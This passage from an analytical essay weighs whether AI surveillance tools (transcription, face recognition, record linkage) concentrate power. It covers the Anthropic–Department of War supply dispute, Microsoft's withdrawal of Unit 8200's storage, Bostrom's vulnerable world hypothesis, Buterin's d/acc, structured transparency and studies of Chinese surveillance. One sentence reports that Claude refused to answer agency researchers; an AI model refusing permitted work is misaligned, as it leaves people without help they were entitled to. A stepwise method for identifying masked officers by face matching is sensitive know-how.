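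The majority also relied on past incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California court had given much less weight to a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency used the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The two courts assessed much the same record under different laws and with different degrees of suspicion.

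Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

That warning matters for any attempt to restrict surveillance by contract. If the majority is right, a supplier that refuses a government's terms may lose more than that contract, because the government can also bar other contractors from using the supplier's products in military work. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

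The designation upheld in Washington remains in force, while the California court has permanently blocked the other one, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, before the full court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

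#### Who should decide

There is a serious argument for the department's position. Writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, so a company's veto over how the armed forces use AI would itself be a kind of power with weak checks on it. The department's account of the talks makes this concern more concrete, because Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

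The digital-rights group EFF took Anthropic's side in court, but in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) it argued that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and a company, and called on Congress to legislate. The two organisations disagree about who was right in February, but both give reasons to think that a supplier's contract is a poor way to settle the question.

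A contractual clause can still be useful when nothing better exists. This clause made the dispute public and forced the department to state its position. But there is no evidence that it prevented any surveillance, since the department denied planning any and Anthropic couldn't have detected a breach.

### Microsoft and the stored phone calls

Microsoft had more control over a customer because it held the customer's data in its data centres. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported on Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Since 2022 the unit had reportedly used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources described an internal slogan of "a million calls an hour" and said that analysts used the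 recordings to help prepare air strikes and find grounds for detaining people. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

The reporters also saw records of about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in Dutch data centres, which they compared to some 200 million hours of audio. At the earlier estimate of about 0.4 cents an hour, transcribing that much speech would cost roughly $800,000, a small sum for an army. Intercepting and storing the calls were probably much larger obstacles, and Microsoft could withdraw the storage.

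Microsoft had already carried out one review, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers. After the August report it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity.

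Microsoft's privacy commitments barred it from reading the customer's data, so it reached this conclusion from its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. This is encouraging for the use-and-access view, because a supplier may be able to detect a forbidden use without reading customer data. Microsoft's rule was also broader than Anthropic's, since it protected civilians of any nationality.

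However, Microsoft acted only after the storage had reportedly operated for about three years and journalists with sources inside the unit had described it. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's decision made the surveillance harder and more expensive for a time, but didn't end it.

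### When the operator controls the checks

In each of these cases, someone had to be able to tell the operator to stop. The people who can do this, such as judges, legislators, journalists and independent suppliers, are also the people a government weakens when it concentrates power. The criterion therefore works best where the danger is smallest. For example, independent courts can enforce a warrant requirement, but a government that has packed its courts can obtain as many warrants as it wants.

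The answer can also change after the system is in place. Suppose a city installs 5,000 cameras under strict rules, with an independent commissioner who approves each search, and this use passes. Four years later, a new government replaces the commissioner with a loyal official. The use now fails, but the cameras, the gallery and the trained staff remain, and only the new government has the power to remove them.

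Even well-established courts may hesitate when a government invokes national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. Their judgement may have been sensible, but a government with emergency powers can create such circumstances more easily than its opponents can.

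A law passed by Hungary's parliament in March 2025 tested the EU's AI Act. It let police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march was a minor offence, with a fine of up to about €500, far too minor to meet the Act's threshold for live identification. But police could film the crowd and search the footage later. The ban on live identification wouldn't cover that, and the Act's duties for later searches will not apply until December 2027. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched in Budapest that June. The police later announced that they wouldn't penalise participants, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

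The criterion also gives almost no help with differential development, which requires deciding which technologies to advance first. Suppose a research funder has two proposals, one for separating overlapping voices recorded at a distance and one for transcribing doctors' dictation. Nobody has used either technology yet, and the funder doesn't know who will operate them or under what checks. The funder could conclude from the criterion only that both are acceptable with the right operators and checks. The marginal-benefit criterion has its own difficulties, but it at least gives a reason to fund the dictation project first.

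### Setting access, logs and contracts in advance

Defenders of the view can point out that a developer makes many decisions before anyone uses a product. It chooses whether to publish the model or keep it on its own computers, which customers to accept, what the software records, and when a contract lets the developer withdraw it. An export licence can impose similar conditions on a foreign buyer. The three suppliers discussed so far made very different choices, and their control differed as a result.

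| Product | Where it runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's downloadable Whisper models | On the user's own computers | Nothing | Nothing after release |
| Anthropic's Claude for defence customers | On government or contractors' systems | Not the customer's requests | Refuse a new contract or a new version |
| Microsoft's Azure | In Microsoft's data centres | Account and usage records | Disable the service |

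A supplier that runs the software itself can also make it refuse certain requests, as some developers have done with requests to identify someone by their face. A funder could use these differences without predicting every user. It might support research on transcribing distant speech only if the resulting model stays behind a monitored service, while letting the dictation project publish its model freely. This turns the use-and-access criterion into a condition on release. It doesn't determine which technologies to develop first, but it could let a useful project proceed that would otherwise be delayed.

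Logging is perhaps the most practical of these measures. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require remote identification systems to record automatically when each search took place, which database it used, which image led to a match and who checked the result. If a police force makes 10,000 searches a year and 50 are improper, an auditor who checks 200 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one improper search, and one who checks 500 has about a 92% chance. An auditor can therefore detect fairly rare abuse by checking a small share of searches, provided the log is complete and improper searches can be recognised from it. The second condition may well hold when an officer looks up a former girlfriend, but it can fail when a minister orders searches for the opposition's organisers and supplies a respectable reason for each one.

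Rules set in advance can also remove some decisions from the operator's control. A log kept by a separate court is harder to alter than one kept by the police. A surveillance contract can end automatically each year unless a parliamentary committee renews it. A determined government can eventually get around both safeguards, but it has to take visible steps, such as changing a law or dismissing a judge, and its opponents may still have time to respond.

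These measures work only while the operator still needs something from someone else. They can constrain a police force that rents its software, storage and updates from an independent company, but not a ministry that downloaded a speech model years ago and keeps its recordings on its own servers, because the ministry needs no further permission.

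## The view that these capabilities can protect people and check power

Ministries and newspapers alike can use a downloaded speech model without anyone's permission. Some people think that arguments about surveillance give too little weight to what transcription, recognition and linkage could do for the public. They make two different claims. The first, about safety, is that monitoring can prevent catastrophes, and people who make it accept that somebody powerful will do the monitoring. The second, about power, is that people can turn the same tools on the officials who watch them. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

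### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the main support for the claim about safety. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that these are hard to produce.

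Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless at least one of three present conditions changes. The first is that states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. The second is that nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. The third is that people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

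Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000 attackers. If each could destroy one city, a system that stopped 99% of them would still let about 80 through. It would have to stop about 99.99% to bring the expected number of successful attacks below one.

To show what this might take, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its output. Transcribing speech already fits within that budget, since 16 hours a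 day would cost about $22 per person per year at the processor prices used earlier. Interpreting continuous video would cost far more.

The system would also need to avoid flagging innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after attackers ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning people at that ratio.

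Even a perfect system of this kind would cover only some of the dangers. It would work best against technologies that let a few individuals cause mass destruction. Bostrom also describes weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and watching citizens would do little to prevent their use. He thinks stronger domestic control could even make wars between states worse.

#### The case against building it

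Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A government that built the system and kept it on standby would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. He still sees a case for building it early, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Bostrom gives no overall verdict in the paper, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

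Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. She concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not currently a good idea. Bostrom's argument can hold even if there are very few attackers, since 8,000 people are already a tiny share of humanity. It becomes much weaker if an attack also takes rare skills or a large team, because most of the 8,000 could not carry one out.

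A partial surveillance system would give much less protection than a complete one. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few attackers would be enough. Surveillance that stopped half of them should have a similar effect. But a government doesn't have to watch everyone to harm its opponents. Cameras across a capital could help it find protest organisers while offering little protection against an engineered pandemic. So the catastrophe argument gives little support to the surveillance that governments have.

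It gives more support to narrow monitoring of dangerous materials. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Inspectors would then watch a handful of laboratories and have little use for face recognition or a population register.

### Turning the tools on officials

The argument that these capabilities can check power starts from the fact that officials leave records too. The evidence on the Xinjiang platform came largely from the officials' own app, and the reporting on Unit 8200 came from insiders and records. Getting the material was probably the hardest part of both investigations. No recognition or transcription model can do that, but software can help once investigators have the material.

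Suppose a bystander films ten police officers beating a protester. The officers have covered their badge numbers, and their commander claims that he can't identify them. Volunteers could proceed as follows:

1. They take the clearest picture of each officer's face from the video and convert it into an embedding.
2. They collect 20,000 photographs from the force's website, graduation ceremonies and officers' public social media accounts. These cover 60% of the city's officers.
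3. They search the photographs for each face. If the software finds 90% of the officers who are there to be found, it will correctly match five or six of the ten. At a false-match rate of one in a million, ten searches will produce only about 0.2 false matches.
4. They link the matches to other records. A caption gives one officer's name, and a leaked duty roster places someone with that name in the district that night.
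5. A reporter looks for independent confirmation, such as a second video, and asks the officer for a response before publishing.

Unlike the police at the railway station, the volunteers are searching for people who are mostly in their gallery, so most matches are right. But if poor footage and the officers' similar ages made the false-match rate ten times as high, there would be about two false matches alongside the five or six correct ones. An innocent officer could then face threats, and volunteers have no formal duty to correct the mistake.

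#### Automated open-source intelligence

Work of this kind is a form of open-source intelligence (OSINT), the practice of drawing conclusions from material that anyone can obtain. It takes skilled people a lot of time, and Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes automating much of it. A reader would click on a politician's statement or a company's announcement and get a short report on the likely motives behind it and what it suggests about facts that aren't public.

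The proposed tool would keep a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, compare each news story with it to draw new inferences, and summarise the important ones. Much of the information it needs, such as financial disclosures and past behaviour, is already public. Forethought thinks that even a basic version, which offered three possible explanations of an event with evidence for each, could improve on news coverage that ignores motives.

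Forethought also acknowledges risks. People with access to private information would have a large advantage, and the analysis would be most valuable where officials hide the most. Officials who knew about the tool would have more reason to release information selectively. The tool could present guesses with too much confidence or help someone plan a scheme against the public. If results keep improving with more computing power, the richest users would get the best analysis.

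Forethought's best guess is that the benefits outweigh these risks, particularly if many people have the tools, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting. It expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users, with the public benefiting mostly through intermediaries such as news outlets. That is a serious problem for the hope of checking power, since the institutions that most need watching may have the tools first.

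### The symmetry criterion

Equal access might not solve this problem. The symmetry criterion marks a capability if the stronger party gains more from it than the people it watches, even when both have equal access. For example, it would mark face matching if an interior ministry gained more than a citizen it watches when both had the same model, with the same accuracy and no limits on use.

| What a match requires | The citizen | The ministry |
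|---|---|---|
| Pictures to search for | A phone, and videos that other people publish | Cameras in streets and stations |
| Photographs to search in | Public pictures, many without names | Identity photographs of nearly all adults, with names and addresses |
| Further information | Whatever people agree to provide | Phone and bank records, which it can order companies to hand over |
| Somebody to act on the result | A newspaper, a lawyer or a complaints office | Officers who can question or arrest the person |

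If a plain-clothes officer photographs a citizen, the ministry can use face recognition to get a name and address within seconds. The same model may return nothing when the citizen photographs the officer, because no public gallery includes him. The ministry can also make itself harder to watch by masking its officers or making it a crime to publish their names, while the citizen may face arrest for wearing a mask.

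It's unclear how to measure who gains more. Suppose the ministry's cameras record 10 million faces a day, while a network of volunteers photographs 20,000. A model that doubles the share of faces each side can name gives the ministry 500 times as many additional names as the volunteers. But the ministry could already name 500 times as many faces, so the ratio hasn't changed. A criterion based on absolute gains would cover almost everything, since a ministry also gets more out of spreadsheets than a citizen does, while one based on proportional gains may not cover face recognition.

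The ministry already had cameras, a register and officers, and lacked only a fast way to match faces. The citizen lacked all of these, so the model alone helps the citizen much less. Face recognition therefore fails the test in most countries, although the case of the ten officers shows that a weaker party can sometimes gather enough photographs to use it well.

Transcription can instead favor the people checking power. Suppose a source gives a newspaper 10,000 hours of recorded ministry meetings. Four reporters, each listening eight hours a day, would need 313 working days to hear them all. A commercial service charging 36 cents an hour could transcribe them for $3,600, and the reporters could then search for a minister's name. They already have the recordings, and they can publish what they find without having authority over anyone. The ministry gains little from transcribing its own meetings,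 since its officials were in the room. But if the recordings are of citizens' phone calls, the ministry has the audio and the officers to act on it, so transcription favors the ministry. How the symmetry criterion classifies transcription therefore depends heavily on who holds the data, which a funder can't learn from the model.

### Defence without a central watcher

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants technology that makes people safer by helping defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to central authorities. He introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), whose title stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The idea is narrower than differential technological development because it adds the condition about central authorities.

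Buterin worries about central power partly because, as *AI-Enabled Coups* argues, AI could free rulers from depending on other people. He also argues in his 2023 essay that a ruler's attention used to be limited, so even a despotic empire usually had places where opponents could hide and regroup. He fears that surveillance and AI will remove this limit, and that a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could control a whole country. He points out that a government can already let a protest happen and quietly find the participants afterwards.

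In his 2025 essay, Buterin applies this worry to Bostrom's freedom tag, objecting that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples include government-funded experiments on viruses, which he thinks may have caused the Covid pandemic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned that putting all power into one organisation for the sake of safety would create a "Big Brother" that nobody could escape. Bostrom accepts that central monitoring could go badly wrong, but weighs this risk against the destruction that monitoring might prevent. Buterin sees the risk as a reason to look for other kinds of protection first.

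Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater tests give early warning of new diseases, and filters clean the air in buildings. People carry pocket devices that detect the virus and put on a mask if the device beeps. Thousands of devices share their readings through cryptography designed to keep the data from being leaked or used for other purposes. About 60% of people follow the advice, which is enough to stop the outbreak. Because the devices detect the virus itself, nobody has to know who is talking to whom.

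Defensive technology works much better against engineered diseases than against cheap nuclear weapons. Air filters can protect people from a virus no matter who released it, but they can't protect a city from a bomb. Bostrom supports promoting defensive technologies, but points out that they can't solve the problem alone where destruction permanently keeps its advantage. The disagreement therefore depends partly on facts about future weapons that nobody knows yet.

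Buterin himself allows for a central mechanism in an AI emergency. If ordinary legal liability seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In one version, a chip in industrial AI hardware would stop it from running without weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so the bodies couldn't switch off one company and spare its rival. This differs from surveillance, which is useful to a ruler because it can single people out.

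### Revealing only the agreed answer

A possible reply to Buterin is that a central system could find a dangerous person without showing its operator information about everyone else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could work. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, since it can indicate whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

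Ordinary surveillance has trouble doing this for three reasons. Once someone has a copy of a recording, the person who supplied it can't control what they do with it. A video that shows whether one suspect was at a station also shows hundreds of other people. And an inspector who sees everything in order to prevent abuse could also abuse that access. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can greatly reduce the last two problems, but they don't think anybody can fully solve the first.

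#### A worked example: a private watchlist check

Suppose police want to know whether anyone on a watchlist is passing through a station, without learning who else is there. Two separate bodies, a court and a privacy commissioner, run the search. Each has the embeddings of the people on the watchlist, but neither sees the passers-by.

In a simplified example with two-number embeddings, suppose the passer-by's embedding is (3, 5) and the watchlist entry is (2, 4). The software calculates similarity by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The camera splits the passer-by's embedding into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, sends one to each body, and deletes the picture.

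| | Numbers received | Calculation | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | (10, −4) | 2 × 10 + 4 × (−4) | 4 |
| Commissioner | (−7, 9) | 2 × (−7) + 4 × 9 | 22 |
| Total | (3, 5) | | 26 |

The partial scores add up to the right answer, although neither body has seen the embedding. In a real system, the camera would draw the parts at random from an enormous range, so one part would reveal nothing by itself. A further cryptographic step would compare the total with the threshold without showing the total to either body. The police would learn only that there was a match, and would then receive the picture or location the rules allowed.

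With the stricter threshold from the station example, 100,000 passers-by produced 63 false alerts and 9 correct ones. The police would receive information on those 72 people and none on the other 99,928. The design can also include safeguards that Trask and colleagues describe. A judge could digitally sign each watchlist entry, and the software could reject unsigned ones. An outside auditor could verify that both bodies ran the agreed calculation, without seeing any faces. Neither body alone could change the threshold or the maximum length of the list.

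Without that maximum, the police could put all 60 million residents on the watchlist, and the system would identify almost everyone while keeping every calculation private. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can enforce a harmful rule as well as a good one, and that people should ask for whom a given flow of information is ideal. The cryptography also requires a great deal of extra computing or communication, and in 2020 the field still lacked general-purpose software for widespread use.

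A government that controlled both the court and the commissioner could add the two parts together and recover every face. It could also replace the cameras with ones that keep the pictures. So the design still relies on independent institutions, as the use-and-access criterion does, but one corrupt official is no longer enough to recover the faces. And if both bodies delete their parts each night, a government that captures them in the fourth year can search future crowds but can't look up who attended a protest in the second year.

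Bostrom proposes structured transparency as a safeguard, in which several independent parties must give permission before a surveillance system can operate. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that is effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The watchlist check is much easier than his freedom tag because the police know in advance who they are looking for. A system that looks for anyone preparing an unknown weapon has to interpret everything everyone does, and it is much harder to write a short rule about what it may reveal.

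### Weighing power against other risks

These arguments concern two risks, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose that, over a century, worldwide monitoring would cut the chance of a devastating attack from 3% to 1% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the total risk rises from 5% to 6%. Now suppose that weapons are easier to make, and that the same monitoring would cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 3%. If the chances of dictatorship are unchanged, the total risk falls from 12% to 8%. These figures are invented, and a different view of how bad dictatorship is could reverse either result.

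A cheap machine that let anybody make DNA at home would spread power more widely, but Bostrom would restrict it because so many people could use it to kill. A power-concentration criterion would not flag the machine. It would flag the worldwide monitoring in both invented cases, because the chance of dictatorship rises by three percentage points in each, even though the monitoring makes the world safer overall in the second.

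## Whether these tools strengthen rulers: the evidence

In both those invented examples, monitoring raised the chance of a dictatorship only because the figures assumed it would. Whether surveillance tools help rulers keep power is a factual question, and much of the disagreement between the four views depends on it. If the tools make no difference, there is no reason to mark them under a power-concentration criterion. If they help any ruler who owns them, there is a case for judging the tools themselves, but if they help only rulers whom nobody can stop, it makes more sense to judge how the tools are used.

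Repressive governments often buy surveillance technology, but at least three explanations would fit that pattern:

- **The tools cause control.** Police find organisers whom they would otherwise have missed.
- **Controlling regimes buy the tools.** They also buy tear gas and armoured cars, and might have been just as secure without the software.
- **Institutions decide the effect.** The same camera network protects a ruler in one country and catches car thieves in another.

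More than one of these can be true. The most detailed evidence comes from China, and most of it concerns face recognition.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested the first two explanations. They collected 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats, from a database of events extracted from news reports. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face-recognition software. The contracts let them separate purchases by the police and other security bodies from purchases by public hospitals, banks and schools. One police contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

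When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police security purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the study's summary figures, that is about 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

This alone doesn't prove that the unrest caused the purchases. A fast-growing city might have both more strikes and more money for technology. The researchers therefore used the weather, which no official controls:

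1. They took 18 weather measurements for each prefecture, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and noted whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.
2. A statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the strongest was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere.
3. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and checked whether police bought more face recognition after quarters with more of it.

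The method fails if the weather affects purchases in some other way, for example by damaging the local economy, but adjusting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result. The method raised the estimated effect on purchases to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. That is probably too high, because the published figure comes from a single random division of the data. The median across 100 divisions was 0.24.

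The software's effect on unrest is harder to measure. Troubled cities buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether conditions that usually lead to unrest had less effect where police already owned more of the software. They found that one standard deviation more software cut the effect by about a quarter, so conditions that would normally have brought 20 extra incidents would have brought about 15. Where police had bought more of both software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which fits the view that the assembled system matters more than its parts.

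The reduction of a quarter is only just distinguishable from chance, and it passes the usual 5% test in two of the four versions of the analysis. It also applies to conditions that favour unrest. In average conditions, owning more software made almost no difference, so the software seems to have reduced surges of unrest without lowering its usual level. The study counts unrest that reached the news, so better censorship could be mistaken for better control. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, but this only partly answers the concern.

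Police also didn't acquire the software at random. Prefectures that bought a lot of it may have been better governed or more inclined to adopt technology in general. To check this, the researchers looked at face recognition bought by bodies outside the security services and found no clear effect on unrest. This gives some support to the use-and-access view, because the effect of similar technology seems to have depended on who bought it. However, this estimate differs from the one for police purchases by only about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain the gap.

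The study is also relevant to the labour-replacement criterion, because a year after buying the software, police forces hired fewer new officers and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Face recognition may therefore reduce the number of people a government needs in some places, although Xinjiang's platform relied on a very large staff.

### What police contracts did for commercial software

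The same contracts also led to more commercial software. In the two years after a company's first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it released about 10 more products than expected, an increase of 49%. About five were for commercial customers, three or four were for governments, and the rest had no clear intended user. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Besides money, police contracts can give a company data, such as street-camera footage, that it can use to train products for other customers.

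Beraja and colleagues compared companies whose first contract came from police in a troubled place with companies whose first contract came from a different kind of agency in a similarly troubled place. The companies with police contracts released about 5.5 more commercial products. After an adjustment for company size and contract value, the gap fell to about two products and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, since the money is one way a contract could help a company. When they used the weather to identify troubled places, a smaller gap remained after the adjustment.

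The figures count new products and upgrades, which is a rough measure of progress. An algorithm classified each product by who it was for, with a median accuracy of 72%. The researchers had to infer political motives from the timing of the contracts, because none of the contracts includes suppressing protest as a stated purpose.

Even so, the finding complicates any attempt to slow surveillance without slowing civilian progress. If a police contract pays for better recognition and a retailer's software uses it the next year, the technology's classification under the marginal-benefit criterion may change after a funder has made its decision. Restricting police purchases could also slow some commercial products, a drawback that supporters of a restriction would have to weigh.

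But the study measures only how police contracts influence commercial software. A funder deciding whether to support captions or cancer screening needs to know how civilian research influences surveillance. The commercial products also come mostly from companies that specialise in recognising faces, and a system that recognises a shop's customers is much closer to surveillance than one that finds tumours.

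### Who buys exported surveillance technology

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, extended this work to other countries. Using mostly company announcements and news reports, they found 1,636 international deals for face recognition and related surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

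Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 deals each to buy this technology, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Buying it is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a government is repressive.

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports had no such bias, and Chinese foreign aid didn't explain the bias in China's exports. It may exist because Chinese companies offer features or prices that these governments particularly want, or because the Chinese government subsidises the sales, but the researchers couldn't test which.

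The timing of the deals is good evidence that autocracies and weak democracies buy surveillance AI when they feel threatened. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, these countries were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import it from China. Imports didn't rise similarly in the years before or after, or in mature democracies. Imports of Chinese weapons followed much the same pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure didn't.

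The evidence that the tools then keep those regimes in power is much weaker. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the imports and the decline, and they don't claim that the imports caused the decline. Elections also worsened where such governments imported American technology during unrest, although that estimate is less precise.

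They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 with below-median imports. This difference rests on just six countries that became consolidated democracies. If imports had no connection with democratisation, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise about 11% of the time.

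Election quality did not consistently decline in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI. This fits the idea that institutions determine the effect. But the measure of election quality covers things such as whether the opposition can run and whether the media are biased. Police could use face recognition to frighten people away from protests without changing any of these.

Counting announced deals also doesn't show whether the buyers installed the systems, whether the systems worked, or whether anyone used them. The researchers knew the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a system for one airport may count as much as a system for a whole city.

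### Linked databases, arrests and public spending

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an older Chinese system that depended more on linking records than on recognising faces. Xu starts from the premise that dictators can't easily tell the few people who would organise a revolt from the many who merely grumble, because people hide their opposition for fear of punishment. It can be cheaper for a ruler without that information to keep most people content through public services, whereas a ruler who has it can arrest the organisers and spend less on everyone else.

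Suppose local leaders spend 10 million yuan a year on benefits that prevent an uprising. Arresting the organisers instead would cost 2 million, but if the police picked the wrong people, an uprising would follow and cost 40 million. If the police had a 50% chance of finding the organisers, the expected cost of relying on arrests would be

2 + 0.5 × 40 = 22 million yuan,

so the benefits would be cheaper. If surveillance raised that chance to 90%, the expected cost would fall to 6 million and the leaders would save money by switching to arrests. In this example the switch happens at 80%.

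Xu tested the idea on China's Golden Shield Project, which the police built in phases. The first phase linked local population databases across the country and connected them to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. It also included internet monitoring tools. When someone on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system could alert local police, who would send officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

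Different places completed each phase at different times. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, ahead of some 280 others, and about 650 counties tried out the cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between places that had a system and places that didn't yet have one. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

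After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on police, prosecutors and courts, and arrested more political activists. They spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer public goods. This is the pattern Xu's theory predicts. It suggests that people who never thought of protesting may also lose services, a harm that a study of protests alone would miss.

The data have weaknesses. Police and court budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. The spending figures end in 2007, only two years after the first prefectures finished. The arrest data come from a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, which human rights groups helped compile and is certainly incomplete. Counties averaged fewer than two detentions over those 12 years, but one had 256, so a few counties could strongly influence the result.

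Xu also considered whether counties that planned more repression got the systems earlier. The central ministry chose the timetable, and a county's past political arrests didn't predict whether it would test the cameras. The results also held in models that adjust for earlier repression. These checks make it less likely that the whole effect comes from repressive counties choosing surveillance, but a county could still have been about to become more repressive for reasons the earlier data didn't capture.

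### A model of preventive repression

Phones and social media help both protesters and police, so it isn't obvious who gains more from better technology. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to model what happens when technology makes it easier for both sides to act. It focuses on preventive repression, meaning efforts to stop an opposition from organising.

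In their model, a government chooses how much effort *r* to put into prevention, and an opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into organising. The government stifles the group with probability S(*r*). If it fails, the group brings down the government with probability G(*p*). The chance that the government falls is therefore

[1 − S(*r*)] × G(*p*).

More effort makes each side more likely to succeed but uses more resources. The government increases its effort when it expects a more active opposition, while the opposition reduces its effort when it expects more repression. The main results follow from this difference.

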